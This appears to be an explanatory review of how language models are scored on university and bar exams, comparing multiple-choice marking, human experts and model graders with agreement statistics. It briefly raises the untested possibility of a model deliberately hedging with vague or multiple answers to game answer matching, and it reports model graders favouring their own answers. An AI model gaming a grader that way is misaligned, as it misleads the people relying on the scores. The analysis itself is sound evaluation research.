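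Many exam questions make no sense without their options. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions in their two natural-language benchmarks because they were too vague or had more than one correct answer, and the remaining questions were skewed towards science and engineering. They would probably have dropped the EPFL question on JOS too, because a model that had to name the situations itself would face a broader question. Answer matching also doesn't suit proofs or programs, which can be correct in many ways. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test what happens when a model deliberately gives vague or multiple answers to increase its chance of a match.

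### Comparing formats within an exam

Most exam studies use a less controlled method, comparing the average score on multiple-choice questions with the average on open answers. This comparison can easily mislead, as the EPFL results show. GPT-4 scored at least 50% in 89% of the courses with multiple-choice questions but in only 77% of those with open answers, which suggests that open answers were harder for it.

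However, the two percentages cover different courses. Thirty-five courses had multiple-choice questions and 42 had open ones, but 15 of those 42 had fewer than ten open questions. If these 15 are excluded, GPT-4 reached 50% in 23 of the remaining 27 courses, or 85%, and most of the gap disappears.

Twelve courses had at least ten multiple-choice and ten open-answer questions. GPT-4 did better on the open answers in eight of them, though in two the difference was less than two points. In one online physics course it scored 56.9% on multiple choice and 86.3% on open answers, while in another it scored 66.7% on multiple choice and 41.3% on open answers. It also did slightly better on open answers when all questions were pooled. When Borges and colleagues asked GPT-4 only to reason first, it averaged 66.4% on open answers and 63.2% on multiple choice.

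The Greek exams show equally large gaps in both directions. These are some of the results of Kyriazi and colleagues without worked examples in the prompt:

| Exam and subject | Model | Closed questions | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School entrance, mathematics | Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 88.9% |
| University entrance, mathematics | Qwen3-32B | 71.0% | 93.4% |
| University entrance, mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.3% | 19.5% |
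| University entrance, Ancient Greek | Qwen3-32B | 75.6% | 64.6% |

In university-entrance mathematics, the larger model, Qwen3-32B, scored much higher on open questions than on closed ones, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored much lower. Both models answered the same questions, so differences between the open and closed questions cannot alone explain this. Guessing may have raised Llama's closed-question score a great deal. If those questions were all true-or-false, its score after correcting for guessing would be 23%, not far from its 19.5% on open questions.

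The correction would only widen the gap for Qwen. Kyriazi and colleagues suggest that larger models can explain their reasoning well even when they struggle to turn it into a choice from a list. The prompts may also have contributed, since the models were told to give just a letter or digit on closed questions but a full answer or detailed reasoning on open ones. At EPFL, telling GPT-4 to reason first raised its score on English multiple-choice questions from 51.8% to 64.4%, but on English open-answer questions only from 62.4% to 67.4%, presumably because it was already writing out much of its working on those.

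A wrong multiple-choice answer earns no marks, while an open answer can earn some for a good start. The model grader in the Greek study sometimes gave a quarter of the marks to a wrong open answer that showed some effort.

Scores on multiple-choice and open questions are hard to compare when the questions cover different material, even if the prompts are identical and the marking is fair. Suppose an exam tests definitions with multiple choice and proofs with open questions. A model that scores 80% on the definitions and 50% on the proofs may be worse at writing answers than at choosing them, or it may know the definitions and be bad at proofs. To find out which, researchers would have to test the same definitions in both formats.

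### What multiple choice is good for

The strongest argument for multiple choice is that marking is repeatable. Once the program has found the letter, anyone with the same key and the same rule will give the same mark. It also saves staff time. Teaching staff at EPFL spent about five minutes on each open answer, or more than 300 hours for the 3,732 they marked.

Multiple-choice scoring offers a smaller saving, or none, when compared with answer matching. Chandak and colleagues found that models write longer replies when they see options, because they often solve the problem first and then go through the list if their answer isn't on it. Over 17 models, generating this extra text cost about as much as the matching, or more. The researchers still suggest reporting multiple-choice scores next to answer matching, because a model cannot raise its score against an answer key by wording its reply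 persuasively.

Quick marking also makes it practical to ask more questions in each course, so the course score depends less on which questions happened to be in the exam. Every EPFL course with multiple-choice questions had at least 20 of them.

A study of whether students could pass with a model's help can allow the model to answer by elimination, because the students would see the options too. Asking the model about each statement separately would reveal more about how well it understands Swiss tax law, and those answers can also be marked with an answer key.

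## Marking open answers by human examiners

To mark proofs and legal analyses consistently, examiners use a mark scheme. But two sensible schemes can give the same answer very different marks.

### One proof, two marks

Suppose a question worth four points asks for a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is always even, and a model answers:

*An odd number has the form 2k + 1. Adding two odd numbers gives (2k + 1) + (2k + 1) = 4k + 2 = 2(2k + 1), which is even.*

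The algebra is correct, but the model has used the same k for both numbers. It has therefore proved only that an odd number added to itself gives an even number, which doesn't cover 3 + 7.

One lecturer gives a point for each step of the reference answer:

| Step | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Writes an odd number as 2k + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses different letters for the two numbers | 1 | 0 |
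| Adds the two expressions correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Takes out the factor 2 and concludes that the sum is even | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |

Another lecturer gives four points for a valid proof, three for a proof with a minor error, one for a proof of a special case and none for anything else. This lecturer would give the answer one point because it proves only a special case.

With a pass mark of 50%, the model passes under the step scheme and fails under the stricter one. The step scheme suits a lecturer who wants to reward progress, and the stricter one suits a lecturer who wants to know whether the answer proves the claim. Two careful graders would agree under either scheme, so their agreement is not evidence that they are using the right one.

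Partial credit can decide whether a model passes an exam. In *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) entered ChatGPT for an algorithms exam at the University of Tübingen, where it scored 20.5 points and needed 20 to pass. The last exercise asked students to prove or disprove a statement about networks in which each link has a numerical weight. The statement was that if only one set of links connects all the points with the lowest total weight, then for any division of the points into two groups, one link between the groups has a lower weight than all the others between them. Three points in a row, joined by two links of equal weight, disprove this. If the middle point forms one group and the outer points the other, both links run between the groups and neither has the lower weight. ChatGPT wrote a long "proof" that the statement was true and got one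 point out of four, without which it would have failed the exam.

In another exercise, ChatGPT drew a wrong diagram and then answered a question about it. The grader wrote "Folgefehler" (a consequential error) next to the answer and gave half a point. Many examiners give credit in such cases so that students don't lose marks twice for the same mistake.

### How far experts agree

Fan and colleagues measured how closely legal experts agree when they mark the same answers. Three of the co-authors, all with a Swiss master's degree in law and a doctorate finished or in progress, independently marked 50 answers from language models on a scale from 0 to 10. An answer that reproduced about half of the reference answer's relevant content was worth about 5 points, and one with 70% was worth about 7. The graders did not penalise legally sound extra material, but they deducted points for errors according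 to their seriousness.

Averaged over the three pairs of graders, the correlation was 0.70, the quadratic weighted kappa was 0.49 and the mean difference was 1.95 points. An invented example shows what these numbers measure. Graders A, B and C mark the same five answers:

| Answer | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
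| 5 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 6 |

B always gives two points less than A. C is as generous as A on average, but disagrees about which answers are better.

The mean difference is the average gap between two graders' marks for the same answer, ignoring which mark is higher. It is 2.0 points for graders A and B, and 1.6 for A and C.

Correlation (here Pearson's r) measures how closely two sets of marks follow a straight line. It is 1 if they follow a rising line exactly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Taking two points off every mark doesn't change it, so A and B have a correlation of 1 even though B is much harsher. The correlation between A and C is 0.8.

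Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement, as Scott's π does, but it also squares the differences, so a single gap of four points counts as much as four gaps of two points:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference for the same answer) / (average squared difference over all pairings of one grader's marks with the other's)

For A and B, this gives 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. For A and C, it gives 1 − 3.2/16 = 0.8. A and B have the same kappa as A and C, but a higher correlation and a larger mean difference. If the pass mark is 5, the model passes when A or C grades it and fails when B does.

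The LEXam graders show the same pattern. The pair with the highest correlation (0.75) also had the largest mean difference (2.14 points). Its kappa was 0.45, the same as that of another pair with a lower correlation (0.66) and a smaller mean difference (1.96 points). Kappa can be lower than a positive correlation only if the graders differ in their average mark or in how widely they spread their marks. Kappa was clearly lower than the correlation for all three pairs, so these experts differed in one or both of these ways.

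Fan and colleagues call this substantial agreement. The agreement is probably enough to tell strong answers from weak ones, especially as the sample included answers from deliberately weak models, which are easier to rank. But a kappa of 0.49 means that the squared disagreements were about half as large as they would be by chance, and a typical gap of two points out of ten is large when a pass or fail depends on the mark.

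Experts agree more often on short questions. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), three people marked 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions, most worth only one or two marks. All three gave the same mark to 76.7% of the answers, and they gave three different marks to only 2.8%. With so few possible marks, graders have less room to disagree than they do on a legal essay.

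### What examiners notice about machine answers

Some of what examiners learn from marking students is misleading when they mark a model's answers. The lecturers who marked SciEx found that some answers were well written but had little content. In students' work, good language usually goes with good content, so a grader who relies on this connection may give a fluent but empty answer too much credit.

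Some models restated the task or described a possible approach instead of solving it. When a question asked whether a statement was true or false and why, they often answered "true" and then argued that the statement was false. The lecturers had seen students make the same mistake. In the theory exam, the two strongest models' proofs sometimes went wrong at the same points as students' proofs.

The models also wrote long answers, sometimes even when the question asked for a brief one. The effect on their marks depends on the mark scheme, though Dinh and colleagues expected the extra length to raise them. Suppose a question asks for two advantages of a database index, and a model lists six, of which only the last two are correct. A grader who credits every correct point gives full marks, while one who reads only the first two gives none.

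The LEXam graders noticed that some models gave correct legal reasoning but cited laws or court decisions that did not exist. Law students normally have a clear idea of the rules they cite, so lecturers who write a mark scheme for students may not think to include a deduction for this.

The SciEx lecturers did not see the models' names, but they knew the answers came from machines. Students usually write by hand, and the models' answers were often longer or repeated the question. This could have made the lecturers stricter or more lenient. Claude 3 Opus averaged 59.4% and the students 45.3%, so leniency would explain the whole gap only if it added about 14 points. GPT-3.5 averaged 32.8%, which was 12.5 points below the students.

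### Hiding the source from the grader

In Tübingen, the graders did not know that a model was taking part. Bordt and von Luxburg gave ChatGPT the exam in the text format the lecturers had used to write it, with even the diagrams described in code. They copied its answers by hand onto an exam paper and put it among those of about 200 students. Ten teaching assistants marked all the papers in one room on one day, each taking one exercise. They showed no sign of noticing ChatGPT's paper. Both ChatGPT and the students gave some strange answers.

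Each exercise was marked by the same assistant for everyone, so a harsh assistant would have lowered marks for ChatGPT and the students alike. This makes the comparison with the student average of 23.9 points fairly trustworthy. ChatGPT got full marks on a programming exercise that students found difficult. It did badly on drawing graphs and working through standard algorithms by hand, which were among the easiest tasks for students.

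The pass is less secure, because one assistant overlooked a mistake that would have lowered ChatGPT's score by half a point, to exactly 20. The percentage is also debatable. Bordt and von Luxburg report 20.5 out of 40, or 51%, but according to the exam's cover page, only the best nine of the ten exercises count. Each exercise was worth four points, so the maximum was 36 and ChatGPT's score was 57%.

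The researchers later gave the same exam to GPT-4, which scored 24 points under the same mark scheme. This time the marking was not blind, which may explain part of the 3.5-point improvement.

*Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics* (Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach for all eight first-year mathematics exams at a British university. The researchers copied 165 answers from a 2025 version of ChatGPT into 40 handwritten scripts. As far as they know, the markers were unaware of these scripts when marking began. ChatGPT averaged 71.1 out of 100 and the 128 students averaged 69.1, a difference that was not statistically significant.

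Take-home exams don't require copying by hand, but the style of an answer can still show examiners that a model wrote it. Ding, Soldà and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*, tested two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-preview, in a third-year algorithms course at ETH Zurich. Students had two weeks for each of two exams. Each exam had four exercises, in which students had to design algorithms and prove that they worked. For each exercise, a member of the teaching team who did no marking generated three answers with each model and submitted the best one. This person also removed signs of machine writing, such as repeated questions, excessive headings and bullet points.

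The graders were doctoral students and former top students of the course. They drafted a mark scheme, the lecturers reviewed it, and doctoral-level graders checked the marks in a second round. The first exam had 134 student submissions and the second had 122.

| | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| First exam (pass mark 50%) | 46% | 62% |
| Second exam (pass mark 60%) | 56% | 92% |
| Exercises with unjustified claims (of 8) | 7 | 3 |
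| Exercises with misleading claims (of 8) | 6 | 1 |
| Exercises with mathematical errors (of 8) | 5 | 3 |

GPT-4o failed both exams and o1-preview passed both. o1-preview's 92% on the second exam is less impressive than it looks, because that exam was easier and the model outscored only 58% of the students. As with the EPFL maximum, choosing the best of several answers probably helped both models. But the students had internet access and may have used AI tools too.

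The researchers define an unjustified claim as a plausible statement without a sufficient argument, and a misleading claim as a wrong argument that the model presents as valid. The mark scheme did not require graders to deduct points for unjustified claims, so they sometimes only wrote a comment. The same applied to students' answers, but the scheme favours the models if they leave out justifications more often than students do.

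Only one grader had suspected anything. The others said they could not tell the machine answers from the students' even after learning which were which. They found misleading claims especially tiring to mark because they had to work out what was wrong with an argument that sounded right. The mark for such an answer depends partly on how much time the grader has.

For one exercise, the lecturers took a well-known problem about a method for satisfying as many logical conditions as possible and rewrote it as a question about electrical circuits. The conditions became wires, and the number of satisfied conditions became the output current. GPT-4o struggled, while o1-preview identified the underlying problem and solved it well.

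Ding and colleagues suspected that o1-preview was drawing on solutions available online, so they tried an exercise from the previous year's exam for which they could find no published solution. On one part, o1-preview gave an answer that looked coherent but did not hold together logically. This fits their suspicion, but a single exercise can't show whether the problem was unfamiliar to the model or simply too hard. Lecturers also want students to learn to recognise a familiar problem in new terms.

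### Essays from the Japanese bar exam

Expert marking can produce much lower scores on a professional exam. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) tested GPT-4o, o3 (a later OpenAI model) and Claude 3 Opus on 21 essay questions from 2021 to 2023. Each model answered every question with three kinds of prompt, giving 189 answers. Seven experts from a Japanese law faculty marked each answer as a whole, considering whether it found the legal issues, applied the law to the facts and had a clear structure.

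The average mark was 25.6 out of 100, just above the 25 that real candidates need to avoid failing automatically. The experts put 162 answers in the lowest band, 17 in "adequate", 10 in "good" and none in "excellent". These marks are not directly comparable with those of real candidates, because the researchers could not fully reproduce the official marking.

Average marks ranged from about 9 in civil law to about 37 in constitutional law. Each subject had only one expert, so the civil law marks may be lower because the questions were harder for the models or because the expert was stricter, and these data are not enough to tell which. Comparisons between models are safer because the same expert marked all of them in a given subject. When the prompt included sample answers and the relevant statutes, Claude 3 Opus averaged 37.1, o3 30.5 and GPT-4o 17.6.

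A law graduate then checked every law and precedent that the models mentioned. Of 441 mentions of precedents, 295 were false, meaning that the precedent did not exist or the model had misreported it. Of 2,575 mentions of laws, 381 were false. With the simplest prompt, 35% of o3's references were false, compared with 12% of GPT-4o's, yet o3 got the higher average mark (29.8 against 16.2). It also cited far more sources. The experts may have judged its analysis better in spite of the false references, or they may have missed some of them, and the total mark alone is not enough to tell which.

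### Course staff as the standard

People who teach a course know what they meant by a question and what students may assume in answering it. In the British mathematics exams, ChatGPT did worst in the Integration module, averaging 53.8 against the students' 66.8. Its solutions relied on results that students usually learn in their third year. The course's markers did not accept those solutions, though a mathematician from outside the course might have. Walker and colleagues had not told ChatGPT what the course covered. The low mark is a fair estimate of what a student would get for these answers, but weak evidence that ChatGPT could not do the mathematics.

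Course staff are also better placed to recognise a valid proof that differs from the reference answer. The pass mark was meant for their marking, so 50% from a stricter outside expert would not mean the same thing.

None of this makes examiners' marks consistent. Yeadon and colleagues point out that unreliable human marks limit what we can conclude from agreement with those marks. In their study of 771 university exam questions, the people who set the questions also gave the reference marks. That is a good reason to trust the graders' knowledge of the subject, but it does not show how closely a colleague's marks would have matched theirs.

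Second marking can catch slips like the one in Tübingen. It can also reveal differences in severity, which examiners can correct through moderation, where they compare marks on a shared set of answers and adjust them. In the invented example above, adding two points to all of B's marks makes them identical to A's. No such adjustment would make C's marks match A's, because A and C disagree about which answers are better. Averaging their marks would reduce the influence of either grader's judgement, and a third grader could help settle the larger disagreements. For the short physics questions, Yeadon and colleagues used the mark that at least two of the three graders gave.

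If graders ignore unjustified claims because the mark scheme does not cover them, adding graders will not help. It also will not correct an error in the reference answer unless one of the graders questions it. Graders who all know they are marking a machine's answers may share the same bias.

Expert marking is also slow. Each LEXam grader needed about ten hours for 50 answers, or twelve minutes per answer. At that speed, one expert would need almost 570 hours to mark a single model's answers to all 2,841 open questions, and marking each answer twice would double that.

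## Marking open answers with a language model

Fan and colleagues paid about $100 for GPT-4o to mark the law exam answers of all the models they tested. An expert would have needed hundreds of hours to mark the answers of just one model. Model graders make large studies of open answers affordable, but their marks are useful only if they are close enough to an examiner's. How close they have to be depends on whether the researchers want to rank models or decide whether a model passes a course.

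### What the grader receives and returns

A model grader usually gets the question, the reference answer, the tested model's answer and the marking scale. It writes its reasons and then a mark, which a program extracts from the text.

One LEXam question concerns a contract between A and B, who live in Switzerland, and C, who lives in France. B wants to start arbitration against A, and the question asks whether Switzerland's Private International Law Act determines the validity of the arbitration clause. According to the reference answer it does not, because the Swiss supreme court looks at where the parties to the proceedings live, and C is not one of them. The tested model answered that the Act applied, and cited the wrong article. The language model grading the answer named the right article, criticised the answer for ignoring where A and B live, and gave it 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.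 A lawyer can check these reasons, but they do not mention anything the tested model got right, so it isn't clear why the answer received 0.2 instead of 0.

Borges and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was a teacher of the course and had to mark strictly. GPT-4 assessed each answer's accuracy and completeness, then rated it "correct" (1 point), "almost correct" (0.66), "mostly incorrect" (0.33) or "wrong answer" (0). An answer worth exactly half the marks therefore gets too many marks or too few, though such errors can cancel out over a course.

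For SciEx, Dinh and colleagues asked GPT-4V and two models with openly available weights, Llama 3 and Mixtral, to give each answer a number of points up to the lecturer's maximum. On text questions, adding the reference answer raised GPT-4V's correlation with the experts' marks from 0.61 to 0.70, and Llama 3's from 0.45 to 0.60. On questions with images, it lowered GPT-4V's correlation from 0.68 to 0.54, but SciEx has only 33 of these. Mixtral was far too generous without a reference answer. It gave full marks to about two thirds of the answers, but the experts had given full marks to fewer than one in five of those.

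In some runs the grader was also given one or two answers that an expert had already marked. This generally helped. But GPT-4V and Mixtral repeated the example's mark a quarter of the time when the only example was another answer to the same question and there was no reference answer. Llama 3 did so 13% of the time, so the repetition by the other two models was probably not all coincidence.

Extra guidance can help some graders and hurt others. For *GREEKBARBENCH*, Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues (2025) had lawyers highlight the passages in each reference answer that a good answer to a Greek bar exam question should cover. They measured how well graders agreed with two lawyers about which tested models were better, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The highlighting raised agreement from 0.72 to 0.86 for GPT-4.1-mini but lowered it for two weaker graders, from 0.82 to 0.75 for Gemma-3-27B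 and from 0.54 to 0.37 for GPT-4.1-nano.

### Eleven courses at EPFL

The 28 members of EPFL's teaching staff who checked GPT-4's marking used the same four grades. They marked GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's answers to 933 questions from 11 courses. Each model had answered every question twice, once with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and once with a "metacognitive" prompt, which also told it to assess its first attempt critically.

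Borges and colleagues report that GPT-4's marks were about 2.75 points higher than the staff's on average. One of the averages behind this figure seems to be a misprint. The staff marks for GPT-3.5's step-by-step answers average 53.7 over the 11 courses, not 57.7 as printed, and with this correction the difference is about 3.7 points. That is still small, but the differences within single courses are often much larger. These are the results for GPT-4's step-by-step answers:

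| Course | Staff | GPT-4 as grader | Difference | Same grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Computer Architecture | 50.4 | 74.9 | +24.5 | 35% |
| Software Engineering | 62.2 | 85.9 | +23.7 | 50% |
| Mathematics of Data | 52.1 | 65.4 | +13.3 | 30% |
| Analysis I | 37.2 | 48.7 | +11.5 | 43% |
| Concurrency and Parallelism | 62.3 | 68.4 | +6.1 | 38% |
| Statistical Physics | 48.9 | 53.7 | +4.8 | 26% |
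| Semiconductor Properties | 74.1 | 78.6 | +4.5 | 59% |
| Advanced General Chemistry | 78.9 | 80.7 | +1.8 | 63% |
| Information and Communication | 76.6 | 74.3 | −2.3 | 59% |
| Applied Data Analysis | 74.8 | 72.3 | −2.5 | 36% |
| Machine Learning for Physicists | 80.8 | 76.7 | −4.1 | 55% |

GPT-4 fails Statistical Physics at a pass mark of 50% if the staff mark its answers, but passes if it marks them itself. The same happens in Advanced Computer Architecture and Mathematics of Data at a pass mark of 60%.

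There are 44 such comparisons, one for each combination of course, tested model and prompt. Ignoring direction, the average difference is 8.6 points and the largest is 25.6. Half of the differences are about 5 points or less, and three courses (Advanced Computer Architecture, Software Engineering and Mathematics of Data) account for most of the large ones. A reader could not have identified these courses from the overall average.

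Staff and GPT-4 gave the same grade to fewer than half of the answers on average. In Applied Data Analysis, their average grades were only 2.5 points apart, yet they agreed on barely a third of the answers. This can happen because GPT-4 tended to give the two middle grades and rarely marked an answer wrong, while the staff used "correct" and "wrong answer" more often. Suppose the staff mark five answers correct and five wrong, and GPT-4 marks the first five almost correct and the other five mostly incorrect. They disagree on every answer, but their averages are 50% and 49.5%.

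A tendency to give middle grades also raises low course scores and lowers high ones. If the staff judged eight of ten answers correct and two wrong, the same tendency would lower the course score from 80% to 59%. The real effect is much smaller, but the table is consistent with it. GPT-4 gave higher marks than the staff in Analysis I, where the staff's marks were lowest, and slightly lower marks in Machine Learning for Physicists, where the staff's marks were highest.

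This cannot explain Software Engineering, where under both prompts GPT-4 marked both models' answers 18 to 25 points higher than the staff did. The staff's comments suggest one possible reason. They noticed long answers that contained relevant information but did not solve the problem, and compared this to students collecting points by writing down everything related to a keyword. They also saw answers about a particular implementation where a student would have understood the question to be about design. A grader that looks for overlap with the reference answer might reward both kinds of answer. But the staff in this course may also have been unusually strict, and the marks alone are not enough to tell.

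In Mathematics of Data, the staff gave GPT-4's step-by-step answers 52.1% and its metacognitive answers 94.5%. GPT-4, used as a grader, gave the same answers 65.4% and 68.9%. GPT-3.5's answers show the same pattern, with the staff's average rising from 50.2% to 76.5% and GPT-4's staying at 56.4%. The metacognitive prompt may have produced much better answers without GPT-4's grades reflecting it, or the staff may have marked those answers more generously, for instance because a different person marked them. If the staff were right, researchers who used GPT-4 to compare the two prompts on its own answers would have measured an improvement of 3.5 points instead of 42.4.

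GPT-4 was a more dependable grader when comparing the two tested models. Over the 11 courses, staff scored GPT-4's answers 9.8 points higher than GPT-3.5's with the step-by-step prompt and 11.6 points higher with the metacognitive prompt. When GPT-4 did the grading, the gaps were 10.7 and 9.3 points. Its leniency in Software Engineering hardly affected this comparison because it raised both models' scores, but such leniency could still lift a model above a pass mark.

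### Whole exams and single questions

Dinh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.948 between GPT-4V's marks and the experts' marks for whole exams, and conclude that strong models are quite reliable graders. The highest correlation for single text questions was 0.727. Both figures come from the best of 14 ways of prompting GPT-4V, but the choice of prompting method made little difference for whole exams, where the lowest correlation was 0.886.

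Averaging over questions explains part of the gap between the two levels. If GPT-4V gives one answer too many points and another too few, the errors partly cancel out in the exam total. The rest of the gap comes from how much the tested models differed. The experts' average scores ranged from 21.5% for the weakest model to 59.4% for the strongest, so a grader could make fairly large errors and still rank the models roughly correctly.

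A simple formula shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the grader's errors are independent of each other and of the experts' marks. Then

r = S / √(S² + E²/n)

where r is the correlation, S is the standard deviation of the experts' marks, E is the standard deviation of the grader's error on one question, and n is the number of questions averaged. Take single questions with S = 30 points and E = 30 points. With n = 1, the correlation is 0.71. Now take exams of 15 questions, about the average length in SciEx. If the exam marks have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is 0.93. If the tested models are all similar and the standard deviation is only 5 points, it is 0.54, although the grader is exactly as accurate as before.

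GPT-4V's marks had a correlation of 0.948 with the experts' across seven very different models, but that doesn't mean it could separate two similar ones. It gave Qwen 42.0% and Mixtral 38.2%, while the experts gave Qwen 35.4% and Mixtral 41.1%. It ranked the other five models in the same order as the experts.

Constant leniency does not affect correlation. A grader that added 15 points to every exam would still have a correlation of 0.948, but it would pass many models that should fail. The average grades GPT-4V gave in SciEx were fairly accurate, ranging from 2.9 points too low to 6.6 points too high.

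GPT-4V's accuracy on single questions also depended on which model's answers it was marking. The correlation was 0.81 for Llava, the weakest model, and 0.48 for Claude 3 Opus, the strongest. Dinh and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V had trouble marking Claude because Claude did better on the exams than GPT-4V. If they are right, a model grader will become less accurate as newer models outperform it. But correlations for different models are hard to compare, since each also depends on how widely that model's marks are spread.

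### When the grader marks its own answers

Without reference answers, GPT-4V always ranked itself above Claude, whereas the experts put Claude 1.2 points ahead. This may be self-preference, a tendency of language models to favour their own answers, or GPT-4V may have failed to recognise correct answers that it could not have produced. In either case the error may have been small, because Claude's lead was narrow and the experts put GPT-4V 1.6 points ahead on English questions without images.

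Borges and colleagues' check shows no sign that GPT-4 favours its own answers. With the misprint corrected, GPT-4 marked its own answers about 3.4 points higher than the staff did, and GPT-3.5's answers about 4.1 points higher.

In LEXam, Fan and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, one of their three graders, favoured its own answers. Compared with how it treated other models of similar quality, it favoured itself by perhaps three or four points. It gave its own answers 56.7%, about 11 points more than GPT-4o (45.6%) and DeepSeek-V3 (44.9%) gave them, but most of that gap is general leniency towards weaker models. Qwen3-32B also gave 54.0% to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, where the other two graders averaged 46.6%, and 50.6% to Apertus-70B, where they averaged 40.8%. GPT-4o did not favour itself. It gave its own answers 66.2%, close to the 66.1% and 67.4% from the other two graders.

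### Taking the lowest of three marks

Fan and colleagues counted only the lowest of the three marks to limit such favouritism. If Qwen3-32B overrates one of its own answers, the mark from GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 replaces it. The rule has a large effect on the scores, as these examples show:

| Tested model | GPT-4o's marks | DeepSeek-V3's marks | Qwen3-32B's marks | Lowest mark for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
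| GPT-5 | 78.1 | 76.5 | 77.6 | 70.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82.2 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 67.4 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 77.6 | 69.3 | 71.4 | 62.9 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 71.0 | 67.8 | 71.3 | 62.8 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 55.4 | 57.4 | 59.6 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.6 | 44.9 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

The combined score is lower than any single grader's score because different graders give the lowest mark on different answers. Suppose one grader gives two answers 8 and 5 points, and another gives them 6 and 9. The graders' averages are 6.5 and 7.5, but the lowest marks for the two answers are 6 and 5, which average 5.5.

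The choice between a single grader and the combined rule can decide whether a model passes. With a pass mark of 50%, Llama-4-Maverick would pass with any one of the three graders but fail under the combined rule.

The rule also lowers scores more for models whose answers the graders disagree on. Claude-3.7-Sonnet is almost three points ahead of Claude-4.5-Sonnet on the average of the three graders' marks, but the two are level under the combined rule. The lowest mark is probably the most accurate when graders disagree because a legal answer contains a subtle mistake, but probably the least accurate when they disagree because the answer takes a valid approach that is missing from the reference answer. The prompt makes the second case more likely because it required graders to penalise additions to the reference answer unless they were certain that these were correct and relevant.

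Taking the lowest of three marks may work partly because it offsets lenient marking, and not only because it counters self-preference. GPT-4o marked 1.19 points out of 10 higher than the human experts on average. The same rule could make scores less accurate with stricter graders. Claude-4-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Pro both marked slightly lower than the experts, so taking the lower of their two marks would move the score further from the experts' mark.

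### The Alt-test

Fan and colleagues used the Alt-test to check whether the combined mark could replace an expert's. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed this test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It requires at least three people who have marked the same 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one person at a time and compares whether the model's marks or that person's are closer to the marks of the remaining people.

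Suppose three experts give an answer 6, 7 and 3 points, and the model grader gives it 5. The model's mark is closer than each expert's mark to the average of the other two experts, although no expert gave the answer 5 points. Without the expert who gave 6, the average is 5, so the model matches it exactly and the expert is one point off. Without the expert who gave 7, the average is 4.5, so the model is 0.5 points off and the expert is 2.5 points off. Without the expert who gave 3, the average is 6.5, so the model is 1.5 points off and the expert is 3.5 points off.

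A statistical test then checks, for each expert, whether the model's share of wins is significantly larger than the expert's share minus an allowance called ε. The allowance reflects the fact that a model is cheaper than a person. The final result is the winning rate:

ω = number of experts the model beats / number of experts

The model passes if ω is at least 0.5.

Fan and colleagues set ε to zero, the strictest value they tried. Three experts had marked 50 answers. The combined mark came closer than the first expert's mark on 36 answers, the second's on 34 and the third's on 37. All three results were significant, so ω was 1. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B each failed the test on their own, while GPT-4o passed with two wins out of three.

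Passing the test is good evidence that, for answers like those in the sample, the combined marks are about as close to an expert's as another expert's would be. Calderon and colleagues' claim that researchers can then confidently rely on the model's marks is too strong for a course score.

One reason is that the experts' marks set the standard, and their marks for the same answer typically differed by about two points out of ten. The more the experts disagree, the easier it is for a model to come closer than one of them. Fan and colleagues also tested "graders" that gave every answer the same mark. One that always gave 4 out of 10 was at least as close as the left-out expert in 51% of comparisons. Although this grader failed the test and the combined mark reached 71%, matching an expert half of the time is clearly easy.

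The Alt-test also does not rule out leniency. GPT-4o passed it on its own, although its marks were 12 points above the experts' average on a 100-point scale. A grader that lenient could pass a model that the experts would fail.

Fifty answers are also too few to check individual courses. They came from 32 of LEXam's 78 legal subdomains. Most of those 32 had only one or two answers, and the other 46 had none. At EPFL, GPT-4 was accurate on average but more than 20 points too lenient in two courses. The LEXam experts would not have noticed a similar problem in a single subject such as tax law.

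Fan and colleagues also tried twelve graders and combinations of graders on the same 50 answers, and chose the cheapest combination that beat all three experts. Choosing it on the same answers used to test it makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new ones. The margins are wide enough that the combination would probably still beat the experts on new answers, but a second sample would have shown whether it does.

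Finally, the pass applies to answers written by language models. Fan and colleagues also had people answer some of the open questions, and the model graders agreed with experts less on those answers than on the models' answers. They therefore decided not to compare models with people on these questions.

### Evidence from 2026

The Alt-test works only if the same people mark every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It replaces one human mark per item with the model's mark and checks whether disagreement among the marks rises by more than a set limit, which is 10% by default.

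Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, and the models passed in 71 of 201 cases. Choosing the best of five prompting techniques for each case raised this to 95, or 47%. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a pass in one subject is weak evidence about another. Yeadon and colleagues likewise report that the validity of model grading in physics depends strongly on the format of the assessment. Omar and colleagues also found that about 100 items were often enough for the test, twice as many as the LEXam experts marked.

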